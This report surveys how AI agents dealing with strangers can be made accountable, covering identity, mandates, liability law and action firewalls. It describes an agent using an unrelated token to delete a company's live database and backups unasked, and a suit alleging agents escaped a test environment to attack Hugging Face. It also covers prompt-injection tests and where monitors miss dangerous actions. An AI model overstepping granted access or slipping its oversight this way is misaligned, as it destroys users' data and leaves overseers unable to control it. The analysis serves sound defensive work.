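# Making AI agents answerable to one another: action firewalls, human checks, reputation, mediation, deposits and insurance

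## Why agents that deal with strangers need outside institutions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a bill or changing a database, while a chatbot only produces text. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents, unlike ordinary software, can work from instructions that leave a good deal unsaid. An agent booking a hotel can start from "somewhere decent near the conference", whereas a booking program needs a date and a hotel code. This flexibility makes agents useful but hard to predict. Companies now let their agents buy from, sell to and negotiate with other companies' agents, often with no earlier dealings between them. The arrangements that might make this safe are outside the agent. They include filters on what it can do, records of what it has done, third parties that settle disputes, and money pledged in advance.

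### How an agent acts, and for whom

Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text. Software called the harness gives the model a task and a list of outside programs it may use. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to one of those programs, such as to order forty chairs from a supplier or pay an invoice. The harness passes the request on, the outside program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text, from which the model produces its next request. The harness also stores the requests, inputs and results in a record called the execution trace. An outsider has the best chance to step in at the tool call, because that is where text turns into action.

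Three parties matter in any dealing. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The provider is the company that builds or operates the agent and offers it to others. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side. Several companies often share the provider's role, with one training the model, another writing the harness and a third running the programs the agent calls. A single model may run as thousands of separate instances, each with its own user, memory and tools.

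### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in its staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential that did not match, searched for another, and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live database and the backups stored beside it, which nobody had asked the agent to do.

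Crane had done much of what vendors recommend. He was paying for the most capable model available and had written safety rules into the project's settings. When asked afterwards to explain, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Abdelwahab of Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token was valid, so the system ran the command as it would have for any authorised program. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

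The next morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive and Crane were in contact, but the disruption had lasted more than thirty hours.

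Standard contracts leave that cost with the customer. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, a customer who lets the product run code without confirmation takes on all the risks, including data loss. The terms also cap Anysphere's total liability at six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a customer paying $40 a month could recover at most $240. Under Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, customers are liable for every use of their access and are told to keep their own backups. Anthropic's consumer terms hold users responsible for all activity under their accounts. PocketOS may have signed different terms with any of these companies. Insurance may not help either. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) points out that cyber policies are written for intrusions, and an agent using valid credentials is not an intruder. Courts have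 not yet settled who is liable, and Anthropic itself warns that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

A better-trained model might have stopped at the mismatch and asked. Such training makes accidents rarer, but it cannot determine who pays for those that still happen. Chan and colleagues compare this to traffic safety. Even a country with excellent driving schools needs traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which change the driver's surroundings. They argue that changes to the model cannot give an injured party someone to hold to account or a way to recover the loss.

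PocketOS had at least chosen the tool it was using. It could read the safety rules and could have replaced the token, but a firm dealing with a stranger's agent can do neither.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, doubt that training can ensure even good conduct once many agents interact. They cite market simulations in which language-model agents divided up products among themselves without being told to collude. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, so examining any one of them alone could have missed the problem. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that capable models form goals of their own and override their safety training to pursue them. That claim rests more on theory, but the case for outside institutions doesn't depend on it, because an agent that guesses wrong, as Cursor's did, causes enough trouble to justify them.

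### Why the usual supports of trust give way

People trade with strangers every day because those strangers have something to lose. A plumber has a name, a licence, a van and customers who talk to one another, and one who floods a kitchen may lose the licence or the van. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes how a tenant's agent has much less to rely on, since it will meet agents from unfamiliar vendors that run models whose origin it cannot inspect. Security checks can show whether someone has tampered with an agent, but an agent that passes them may still be bad at its job.

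Copying makes it unclear even who made a promise. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates the exact copying of an agent's skill under different market rules. In an ordinary market for tasks, the copy enters as a new supplier, which owes the work and collects the payment. Under a rule called copy-and-clear, the original owner licenses the skill, and a temporary program with no account of its own does the job and disappears. The computer logs are identical in both cases, so a counterparty cannot tell from the technology alone who owes what. The simulation shows only that such rules can run.

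An agent's name is also a weak basis for trust. Online sellers have always been able to open new accounts, but a platform ban, a lawsuit or the cost of starting again usually discourages them. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that much of this deterrent disappears where anyone can register an agent without proving who they are, since the person in control can drop a disgraced agent and launch another at little cost. For the same reason, one party can run many false identities at once. A less obvious problem is that a provider can keep an agent's name but replace the underlying model overnight, so that others judge the new model by the old one's good record.

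An agent also has nothing of its own to lose. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent without a legal entity to sponsor it cannot use ordinary financial services or enter a binding agreement. Some legal scholars would make agents into legal persons that can sue and be sued. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) explains that agents would then need assets in their own name, under their own control, that a court could seize. Until then, any compensation has to come from a person or company behind the agent, and the injured party first has to find them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that this will get harder as agents split and form swarms, because the law has no settled way to tell where one agent ends and the next begins.

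Switching providers may also protect customers less when the providers are agents. A customer can sack a careless plumber and hire another, because even two careless plumbers make different mistakes at different times. Thousands of agents may run on the same model and share its faults, so a replacement may fail in the same way, and many losses can occur at once.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

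Two ideas from the economics of insurance explain much of what goes wrong when one side of a deal knows more than the other.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A driver who has bought full cover for a hire car will squeeze it into a parking space they would never try with their own. A provider deciding whether to spend another month on testing faces a similar temptation if its contracts cap what it owes at a few hundred dollars, because others would bear most of the cost of an accident. Public criticism can also push providers to take care. Within days of Crane's public complaint, Railway had changed its system so that deletions sent by programs stay reversible for 48 hours, as deletions made by hand already were. But that complaint drew millions of views, and most injured customers will not reach so many people.

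Adverse selection is the tendency for the riskiest parties to be the most eager buyers of insurance. If an insurer offers dental cover to everybody at one price, people who already have a toothache will sign up first. Their claims push up the price, and people with healthy teeth leave. A marketplace that guaranteed every provider's agent for the same flat fee would soon have this problem, because providers know far better than the marketplace how often their agents fail.

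Moral hazard and adverse selection need different remedies because the first concerns how parties behave after they sign and the second concerns who signs. Leaving part of the loss with the party that can prevent it reduces moral hazard by making that party somewhat more careful. Assessing each party before admitting it or setting its price reduces adverse selection by keeping high-risk parties from joining in disproportionate numbers. An arrangement that pays victims promptly but does neither may well increase the number of victims.

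### What each mechanism does and what it depends on

The proposed safeguards do five different jobs.

| Job | Main mechanisms | How it works | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Action firewall, spending limits | Blocks or holds a tool call before it takes effect | Information on which counterparties are risky; someone to decide the held cases |
| Check | Human approval, verification of claims | Examines an action or a claim before anyone relies on it | A filter that keeps the number of cases small; a trace to examine |
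| Inform | Reputation record | Shows future counterparties how an agent has behaved | An identity that lasts; sound findings about past disputes |
| Change incentives | Mediator, contract, deposit | Makes keeping a promise pay better than breaking it | A way to establish that someone broke it |
| Compensate | Deposit, insurance | Moves money to the injured party | Proof of the loss; records from which to set a price; prevention that keeps claims rare |

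An action firewall is a filter outside the agent that applies written rules to each tool call. A mediator is a third party that agents can let decide for them, and it acts by a rule published in advance. A deposit is money locked up beforehand and paid out if a promise is not kept. It appears twice in the table because the fear of losing it discourages breaking the promise beforehand, and the payment compensates for the breach afterward.

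*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the field differently, first into prevention and recovery, then by who must act: the organisation deploying the agent, the parties to an agreement, or whoever runs the shared infrastructure. This helps with assigning work, but it puts reputation records and smart contracts (programs on a shared public ledger that hold and pay out money by fixed rules) under prevention, even though they fail for different reasons. A reputation record is useless if agents can change their names. A smart contract can hold money from an anonymous party, but it still needs a source of information about whether the goods arrived.

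The mechanisms also differ in speed. Arbitrators, who decide disputes, and cancellation periods can undo a bad agreement, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that they work only at human speed. At PocketOS the damage was complete in nine seconds. Any irreversible action therefore has to pass a filter or a human check before it happens, and the slower mechanisms can deal only with what gets through.

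The mechanisms can do more together than any of them can alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes graduated authority, under which agents with little standing face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong record work with almost no interference. The record then determines how strict the filter is, and the prospect of looser limits gives providers a reason to protect the record. But errors in the record also become errors in the filter. An agent can build up a high score by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, and a filter that relies on the score will loosen its limits just as the agent moves on to large ones.

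### A worked example with invented figures

Take an invented firm whose purchasing agent buys from suppliers' agents. It places 1,000 orders a year of $10,000 each, so $10 million a year passes through it. Without safeguards, 10 of those orders go bad, perhaps because the goods never arrive or turn out to be useless, and each bad order loses the firm $8,000. The yearly loss is

10 × $8,000 = $80,000.

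The $80,000 yearly loss from bad orders averages $80 across all 1,000 orders, so a safeguard that costs more than $80 an order loses money even if it stops every bad one. If a safeguard stops a share *s* of the bad orders and costs *c* dollars an order, the firm gains $80,000 × *s* − 1,000 × *c* a year. A safeguard that stops half the bad orders therefore breaks even at $40 an order.

The calculation changes if the firm knows which orders are more likely to be bad. Suppose a reputation record let it pick out 50 doubtful orders, including 8 of the 10 bad ones. If human checks caught all 8, they would save $64,000, so the firm could spend up to $1,280 on each of the 50 checks without losing money, leaving aside the cost of the record.

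For now, the firm bears the whole $80,000, and the providers of the suppliers' agents pay none of it. The figure is an average, and is a reliable guide only if the bad orders have separate causes. If many suppliers' agents ran on one model and a faulty update spoiled 100 orders in a week, the firm would lose $800,000, as much as it expects to lose in ten years.

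## Establishing who answers for an agent

A supplier's agent has no assets of its own, so the purchasing firm can recover part of its $80,000 a year only from the person or company behind the agent. Establishing who that is takes four steps: giving the agent a lasting identifier, binding the identifier to a legal person (a human being or a registered company), recording what that person authorised, and letting counterparties check all of this before they deal. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) reports that every major cloud company released a system for identifying agents in the eighteen months to April 2026, but that these systems share no standard.

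### Giving the agent a name that lasts

The name could belong to an application or to each running instance of an agent, and the right choice is not obvious. Many online services admit programs through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application a token to present instead of a password. Sharif (2026) objects in *Agent Identity Framework* that OAuth identifies the registered application, not the agent running inside it, which picks actions that nobody listed in advance. If one of a hundred instances goes wrong, the service cannot tell which, and revoking the application's access cuts off all hundred. Sharif would give each running instance its own secret key to sign every action, so that anyone could later check which instance did what.

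An instance may live for only a few minutes, though, and nobody can build up a good name in that time. A counterparty deciding whether to deal needs a name that stays the same from one deal to the next. The instance's key matters mostly once something has gone wrong. Engineers were still working through this distinction in November 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

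One candidate for the lasting name comes from the Agent Name Service, in *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. Its draft specifications tie an agent to a web domain, a certificate and an entry in a public log. The sample name on its site includes a version number, which would let counterparties notice an update that the provider declares. A provider that swaps the model and leaves the number alone would still get away with it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem: nobody has a settled way to prove that the agent now running is the one somebody approved. (GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, oversees a worldwide system of company identification numbers.)

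In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a widely used protocol, and found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic way to verify identity.

### Why a free name is worth little

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model what happens when anyone can discard a name. Players from a large population are repeatedly paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do well by cooperating but each does better by cheating a partner who cooperates. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. If names are permanent, the players can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who has cheated. But if new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players can then still cooperate most of the time, but only by treating every newcomer badly at first. Friedman and Resnick prove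 that no other stable arrangement does substantially better.

A party gains *g* by breaking a promise and loses *f* by starting again under a new name, so it benefits from doing both whenever *g* is greater than *f*. Registration is free, so *f* has to come from an entry fee or from the poor treatment of newcomers.

Suppose a supplier gains $8,000 by keeping the purchasing firm's money and shipping nothing, while an honest supplier makes $1,000 on an order. The firm would have to deny each newcomer the profit on eight orders to make starting over under a new name cost as much as one theft brings in. Honest newcomers would lose that $8,000 too, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

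*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "identity shedding", in which an agent takes a new name and drops the record and debts attached to the old one, but keeps its money and everything it has learned. The paper compares this to a shell company and proposes credentials that an agent cannot transfer or leave behind. Such credentials help only if the same owner can't get another one under a new name.

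Douceur (2002) showed in *The Sybil Attack* that a network without a central authority to issue identities can't rule out Sybil identities (many false identities under one party's control), except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. If each newcomer has to prove that it is a separate party by solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute, someone with the power of 1,000 ordinary computers can pass as 1,000 parties. Unless everybody has to solve a puzzle at the same moment, even one ordinary computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities. Vouching fails in a similar way. If three accepted members can admit a newcomer, anyone who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit the rest.

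The damage can be large even with ordinary accounts. Chan and colleagues cite a man who fraudulently obtained more than $10 million in Spotify royalties by automatically generating music and streaming it through multiple fake accounts.

Friedman and Resnick favoured giving each person one free name per marketplace and never replacing it. An issuer would check that nobody got a second name, and cryptography would keep even the issuer from learning which name belonged to whom. An agent's name also has to be tied to something scarce, such as a bank account, a company registration or a human body, to be worth anything.

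### Binding the name to someone

Chan and colleagues define identity binding as checking who somebody is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only in a dispute, much as internet providers can identify a customer to criminal investigators.

| Way of binding | What the counterparty learns | Cost | Privacy | Main way to fake it |
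|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform account | That a platform knows the owner | Low for the user; the platform pays for the checks | The platform sees every deal | Stolen or bought accounts |
| Signed delegation credential | Which company, and which officer, authorised the agent | A yearly registration fee and the care of secret keys | Reveals the company's dealings to those who check | A stolen key, or a shell company with genuine papers |
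| Public registry entry | Which key or web domain controls the agent | Very low | Anyone may be able to follow the agent | Registering many names |
| Proof of a unique human | That a real person is behind the agent, but not who | A scan or document check for each person | Good towards counterparties; the issuer may handle biometric data | Renting or buying another person's proof |

Platform accounts are the furthest along, because banks already have to identify their customers. Fisher and McCormack point out that an agent paying through a company such as Stripe inherits those checks, whereas one paying from a bare cryptocurrency wallet leaves no person, company or jurisdiction to pursue. Payment networks are building on this advantage. In September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa launched a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted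 agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). In November Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, which relies on payment credentials for verification, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). The drawback is that the identity belongs to the platform, which can withdraw it.

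A public registry gives nobody that power, but one built on cryptographic keys alone can prove only that a certain key signed something. In Fisher and McCormack's example, it cannot prove that the key belongs to Jane Smith, finance chief of Acme Corp in Delaware. ERC-8004, a set of registries for agents on the Ethereum ledger, therefore needs some other link to a legal person before it can help an injured party collect compensation.

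Proof of a unique human, by contrast, helps a service set limits per person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a credential that an issuer gives each person only once and that the holder can use on different services without those services being able to link the uses. A marketplace could then allow each human three trial orders, however many agents that human runs. The best-known service, World, checks uniqueness by scanning the iris, and in 2024 privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop collecting scans. The credential also doesn't help much with liability, since nobody can sue an anonymous person, so for a $10,000 order the purchasing firm should want a named company.

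Naming the person behind an agent can compromise their privacy. Flanagan imagines someone who sends an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. The airline needs very little of this information, but if every service sees the same identifier, or receives the full instructions, someone can learn about the condition, the budget and the interview.

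### Recording what the principal allowed

Knowing whose agent it is does not show whether the agent had permission to act. GLEIF proposes a chain of signed credentials to establish this. The chain starts with the company's registered number, continues with a credential for a named officer, and ends with a mandate from that officer to the agent, which GLEIF calls an Agent Mandate Credential. The mandate specifies which actions the agent may take, up to what amount, with which counterparties and until when.

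In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit. The agent sends the whole chain with each payment instruction. Before paying, the payment company checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the transaction with the mandate's limits. The agent never handles the passwords to the company's account.

The purchasing firm's mandate could be just as short: orders of up to $10,000 each, from approved suppliers, until the end of the year. A similar limit on the PocketOS token would have saved the database if the host had enforced it.

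GLEIF suggests that tight mandates could make up for the lack of a universal way to identify agents, since what matters most in a dispute is who controls the agent and what they allowed. That seems right for a single deal but less convincing for reputation, because a counterparty can't learn from a new mandate how the agent behaved under the last one. GLEIF also has an interest in the proposal, which extends its own system. It has not yet defined the credential's exact format or settled whether an agent may pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent, and payment companies have no standard interface for checking the credential.

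### Checking before the deal

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, gives a service three things to check before it acts on an agent's request. The first is whether a valid signature shows who sent the agent. The second is whether that person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. The third is whether the action stays within the service's own limits, which may include requiring a fresh confirmation from the person. If any check fails, the service refuses and gives a reason. Otherwise, it acts and sends the person a receipt.

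Some agents will arrive with no signature because they work inside the user's own browser and look exactly like the user. No identity scheme can detect these agents, so Loosemore proposes putting limits on the action itself, which apply whether the user or an agent is clicking.

Checking takes time as well. GLEIF estimates that a computer can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has recent copies of the issuers' keys and cancellation lists, but needs several seconds if it must fetch them. At 28 million purchases a day, GLEIF's figure for rides, groceries and similar consumer payments in the United States, checking against stored copies would take less than one server running all day, while fetching fresh ones would take thousands of servers. Large payment companies will therefore work from stored copies, and a mandate that someone cancelled a minute ago may still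 pass. The purchasing firm, with 1,000 orders a year, has time to fetch fresh lists for every order. If two of its ten bad orders came from suppliers using false names, and the check stopped both, the firm would save $16,000 a year, so the check would be worth paying up to $16 an order for.

### A shirt that nobody asked the agent to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, Fortune, 2026) gives an example of how the evidence can fail even when everyone keeps accurate records. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order through the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. None of these records connects the charge to the task.

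The user may have approved the agent's access token weeks earlier for shopping in general, so the token still works at checkout even though the user has told the agent not to buy, because that instruction stays inside the provider's system. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each user request into limits that other companies' systems can apply, such as searching for fifteen minutes, buying nothing and passing no purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits and the provider would sign them. Every later request would carry a reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the limits before completing a sale. Each company would store the number in a record that reveals later tampering.

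The technical parts of this look feasible. The incentives are harder, because a retailer has little reason to turn away a paying customer's agent unless it must refund purchases that the customer never authorised. Whether it has to give those refunds depends on rules about who bears the loss.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, already creates records of the limits a user approved and of what each party saw. But AP2 does not determine who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence, Luitel notes. Other bodies are working on neighbouring pieces:

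- The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for logging in, began work in April on how agents authenticate and pay, using contributions from Google and Mastercard.
- EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let the parties to a payment look up what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).
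- The IETF declined a request for a session on tracing agents' delegated authority in July, as the history of Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, records, but held one in November.

In February, the US government's standards agency, NIST, published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's first effort covers agents working inside an organisation and leaves out agents that arrive from untrusted sources, which the purchasing firm deals with every day.

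The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, comes closer. It covers agents that a user has authorised in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require them to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking one company's records to another's, so each party to the shirt dispute could comply without resolving the dispute.

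### Who is liable when an agent errs

The law between the firm and a supplier is fairly clear. US state laws on electronic transactions allow software to conclude a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms, so a supplier whose agent accepts an order generally owes the goods. Companies have had little success avoiding liability by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

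Claims against the company that built the agent are less certain. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that US courts could treat an agent as a product or as a service. If it is a product, the maker is usually liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the maker was careful, and the injured party can claim against any company in the supply chain. If it is a service, the question is whether someone took reasonable care. A principal could then be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. A principal with enough control over the agent's work could also be liable for its conduct even if the principal was not at fault, as employers are for employees.

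The main argument for holding providers liable is that they can prevent accidents most cheaply, since users cannot inspect a model for defects or repair it. Providers reply that they cannot foresee what users will do with their agents. Gabison and Xian expect providers and users to divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who bears it by default.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms cap liability at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, while Anysphere's use the previous six. If the purchasing firm paid $500 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $6,000 even under the twelve-month cap, which is less than it loses on a single bad order.

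A cap binds only those who agreed to it, and the firm has no contract with the companies that built its suppliers' agents. It could try to sue them for negligence, but US courts often refuse such claims when the person suing has no contract with the defendant and has lost only money. In practice the firm's best claim is against the supplier, so it needs the supplier's legal name before it pays.

California is testing a different approach in court. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI because its agents had escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had sent the agents, so OpenAI was both the provider and the principal. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it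 knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state is suing under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, a claim more familiar from pollution cases. It wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and take away the company's profits from the practices the state objects to, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Hugging Face might receive nothing even if the state wins completely, since the complaint's title lists penalties and court orders but no damages.

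A federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would help such victims more directly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

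## Filtering actions before they take effect

If an order goes wrong, the purchasing firm can try to recover its money from the supplier, but this takes time and may fail. If an action firewall stops the payment before the money leaves the firm's account, the firm doesn't need to recover it.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the firm's agent reads an email, apparently from a supplier, announcing new bank details. The agent then makes a tool call to pay a $10,000 invoice to the new account.

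The harness passes the call to the firewall instead of the bank, so the payment is still only a request. The firewall then collects the facts its rules need: whether the account is on the firm's supplier list, whether the invoice matches an order, and what the agent had read before it decided to pay. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes such facts from the company's own records and ignores claims made by the agent or in its messages. A claim in an email that the finance department has already approved the change therefore doesn't count as approval.

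Next, the firewall tests the call. LEANGUARD's rules are permits, requirements and prohibitions, and it lets a call through only if

(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (every check ran without error).

The last condition matters when a record is missing. If the supplier list won't load, the firewall can't check whether the account is on it, so it blocks the payment.

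LEANGUARD can only allow or refuse a call. Other firewalls can also hold a call until a person decides, which suits a payment that is unusual but may be fine. When LEANGUARD allows a call, it records the decision before releasing the call, so an agent that gets no reply from the bank can't simply pay again. When it refuses a call, it can send the agent the failed rule and a suggested remedy, such as asking the customer to confirm. In tests with five Qwen models, agents that got this explanation recovered 48 refused actions, compared with 34 for agents that got only a refusal.

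### A rule in words and in logic

To deal with the email about new bank details, the firm might write this rule: do not pay an account that is not on the supplier list if an outside message could have influenced the payment. In logical form:

Block(*a*) ← Payment(*a*) ∧ ¬Listed(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*)

Tainted(*x*) ← Outside(*x*)

Tainted(*x*) ← DependsOn(*x*, *y*) ∧ Tainted(*y*)

The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first line blocks an action that is a payment, goes to an unlisted account and is tainted. The other two lines define "tainted". Anything from outside the firm is tainted, and so is anything that depends on something tainted. The email came from outside, the agent's decision to pay depends on the email, and the payment depends on the decision, so the firewall blocks the payment.

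*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this form in a filter called FORGE. Its example rule stops an agent from sending secrets to an outside address after the agent has read an untrusted document. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, along with what each may have depended on, and traces those links back from the proposed action.

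FORGE cautiously treats each new message in a conversation as depending on all the earlier ones, because a language model could draw on any of them. A purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails all day, so before long everything it does is tainted, and the rule amounts to "pay only listed accounts". Palumbo and colleagues also tested narrower rules, which check whether the user asked for the action and where a particular input, such as an account number, came from.

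FORGE guarantees that no action its rules forbid will take effect, as long as every action passes through it and the facts it receives are correct. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation of policies from words into logic. If a model leaves out a clause when translating a company's policy, FORGE will enforce the wrong rule.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | What it tests | Example for the purchasing firm | Main weakness |
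|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Whether the agent may use this tool at all | The agent may place orders but not change the payroll | Cannot tell a good order from a bad one |
| Condition on inputs | The amount, account or date in the call | No order above $10,000 | Misses whatever nobody thought to forbid |
| Rule about origin | Where the inputs or instructions came from | No payment to an account number taken from an email | Blocks useful work that depends on outside messages |
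| Second model's judgement | Whether the action fits what the user asked for | "Restock the kitchen" does not cover a $9,000 espresso machine | Slower, and its mistakes are hard to predict |

Palumbo and colleagues compared several of these on AgentDojo, a test in which agents do banking, travel and office work while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. Without a filter, 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the agent, built on GPT-4o, completed 83.7 per cent of its ordinary tasks. A permission list drawn up for each task cut successful attacks to 3.1 per cent and completed tasks to 73.4 per cent. The strictest rule about origin forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. Under that rule, 0.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed a third of its tasks. Under the narrower rules, 0.9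 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5 per cent of its tasks.

The simple list therefore gave most of the protection while lowering task success by about ten points. The narrower origin rules stopped most of the remaining attacks but lowered task success by about twice as much.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared written rules with a model's judgement on 300 test actions, most of them the kind of computer commands that coding agents issue.

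| Method | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 forbidden text patterns | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| 170 written rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| A model's judgement alone | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.3 s |
| Written rules, then a model's judgement | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1.5 s |

Yang wrote both the rules and the test actions, so the results probably overstate how well the rules work. It is still plausible that adding a model's judgement catches most of what the rules miss, but causes more false alarms and a delay nearly a thousand times longer. A delay of a second and a half would annoy a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands, but it hardly matters for a $10,000 order.

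Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that judges the actions of the company's coding agent in everyday use. The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions, and removes what the agent has read so that planted instructions can't reach the judge. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders it.

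The second pass cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. But it raised the share of missed cases from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judging model identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as one to clean up some proposed code changes, as permission for the dangerous action.

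Anthropic later tested the filter on a larger scale and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it blocked 89 per cent of 1,053 dangerous commands. With the filter on, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models. This is weak evidence for the filter, since attacks on recent Claude models without it succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time.

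besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much less favourable stress test. Over 253 actions, the filter missed 81 per cent of those it should have stopped and flagged 19.8 per cent of the others. That is a second-hand account of scenarios meant to put the filter under pressure, so it deserves less weight. Still, the spread between 11, 17 and 81 per cent missed is a good reason not to carry a miss rate from one kind of work to another. The filter matters to many people either way. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started with it switched on under every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

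### Where to put the filter

A filter can test only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight filter arrangements, including one with no filter. They then work out which paths each arrangement covers.

A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the tools. It can read each request in full, but it reliably covers only one of the 15 paths, or three if the company also routes local tools through it. A filter inside the harness covers five. A filter in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13, but it receives only low-level events, such as a program opening a file or contacting an address. It could detect that the agent had contacted a supplier's server, but not whether the agent had ordered one chair or four hundred.

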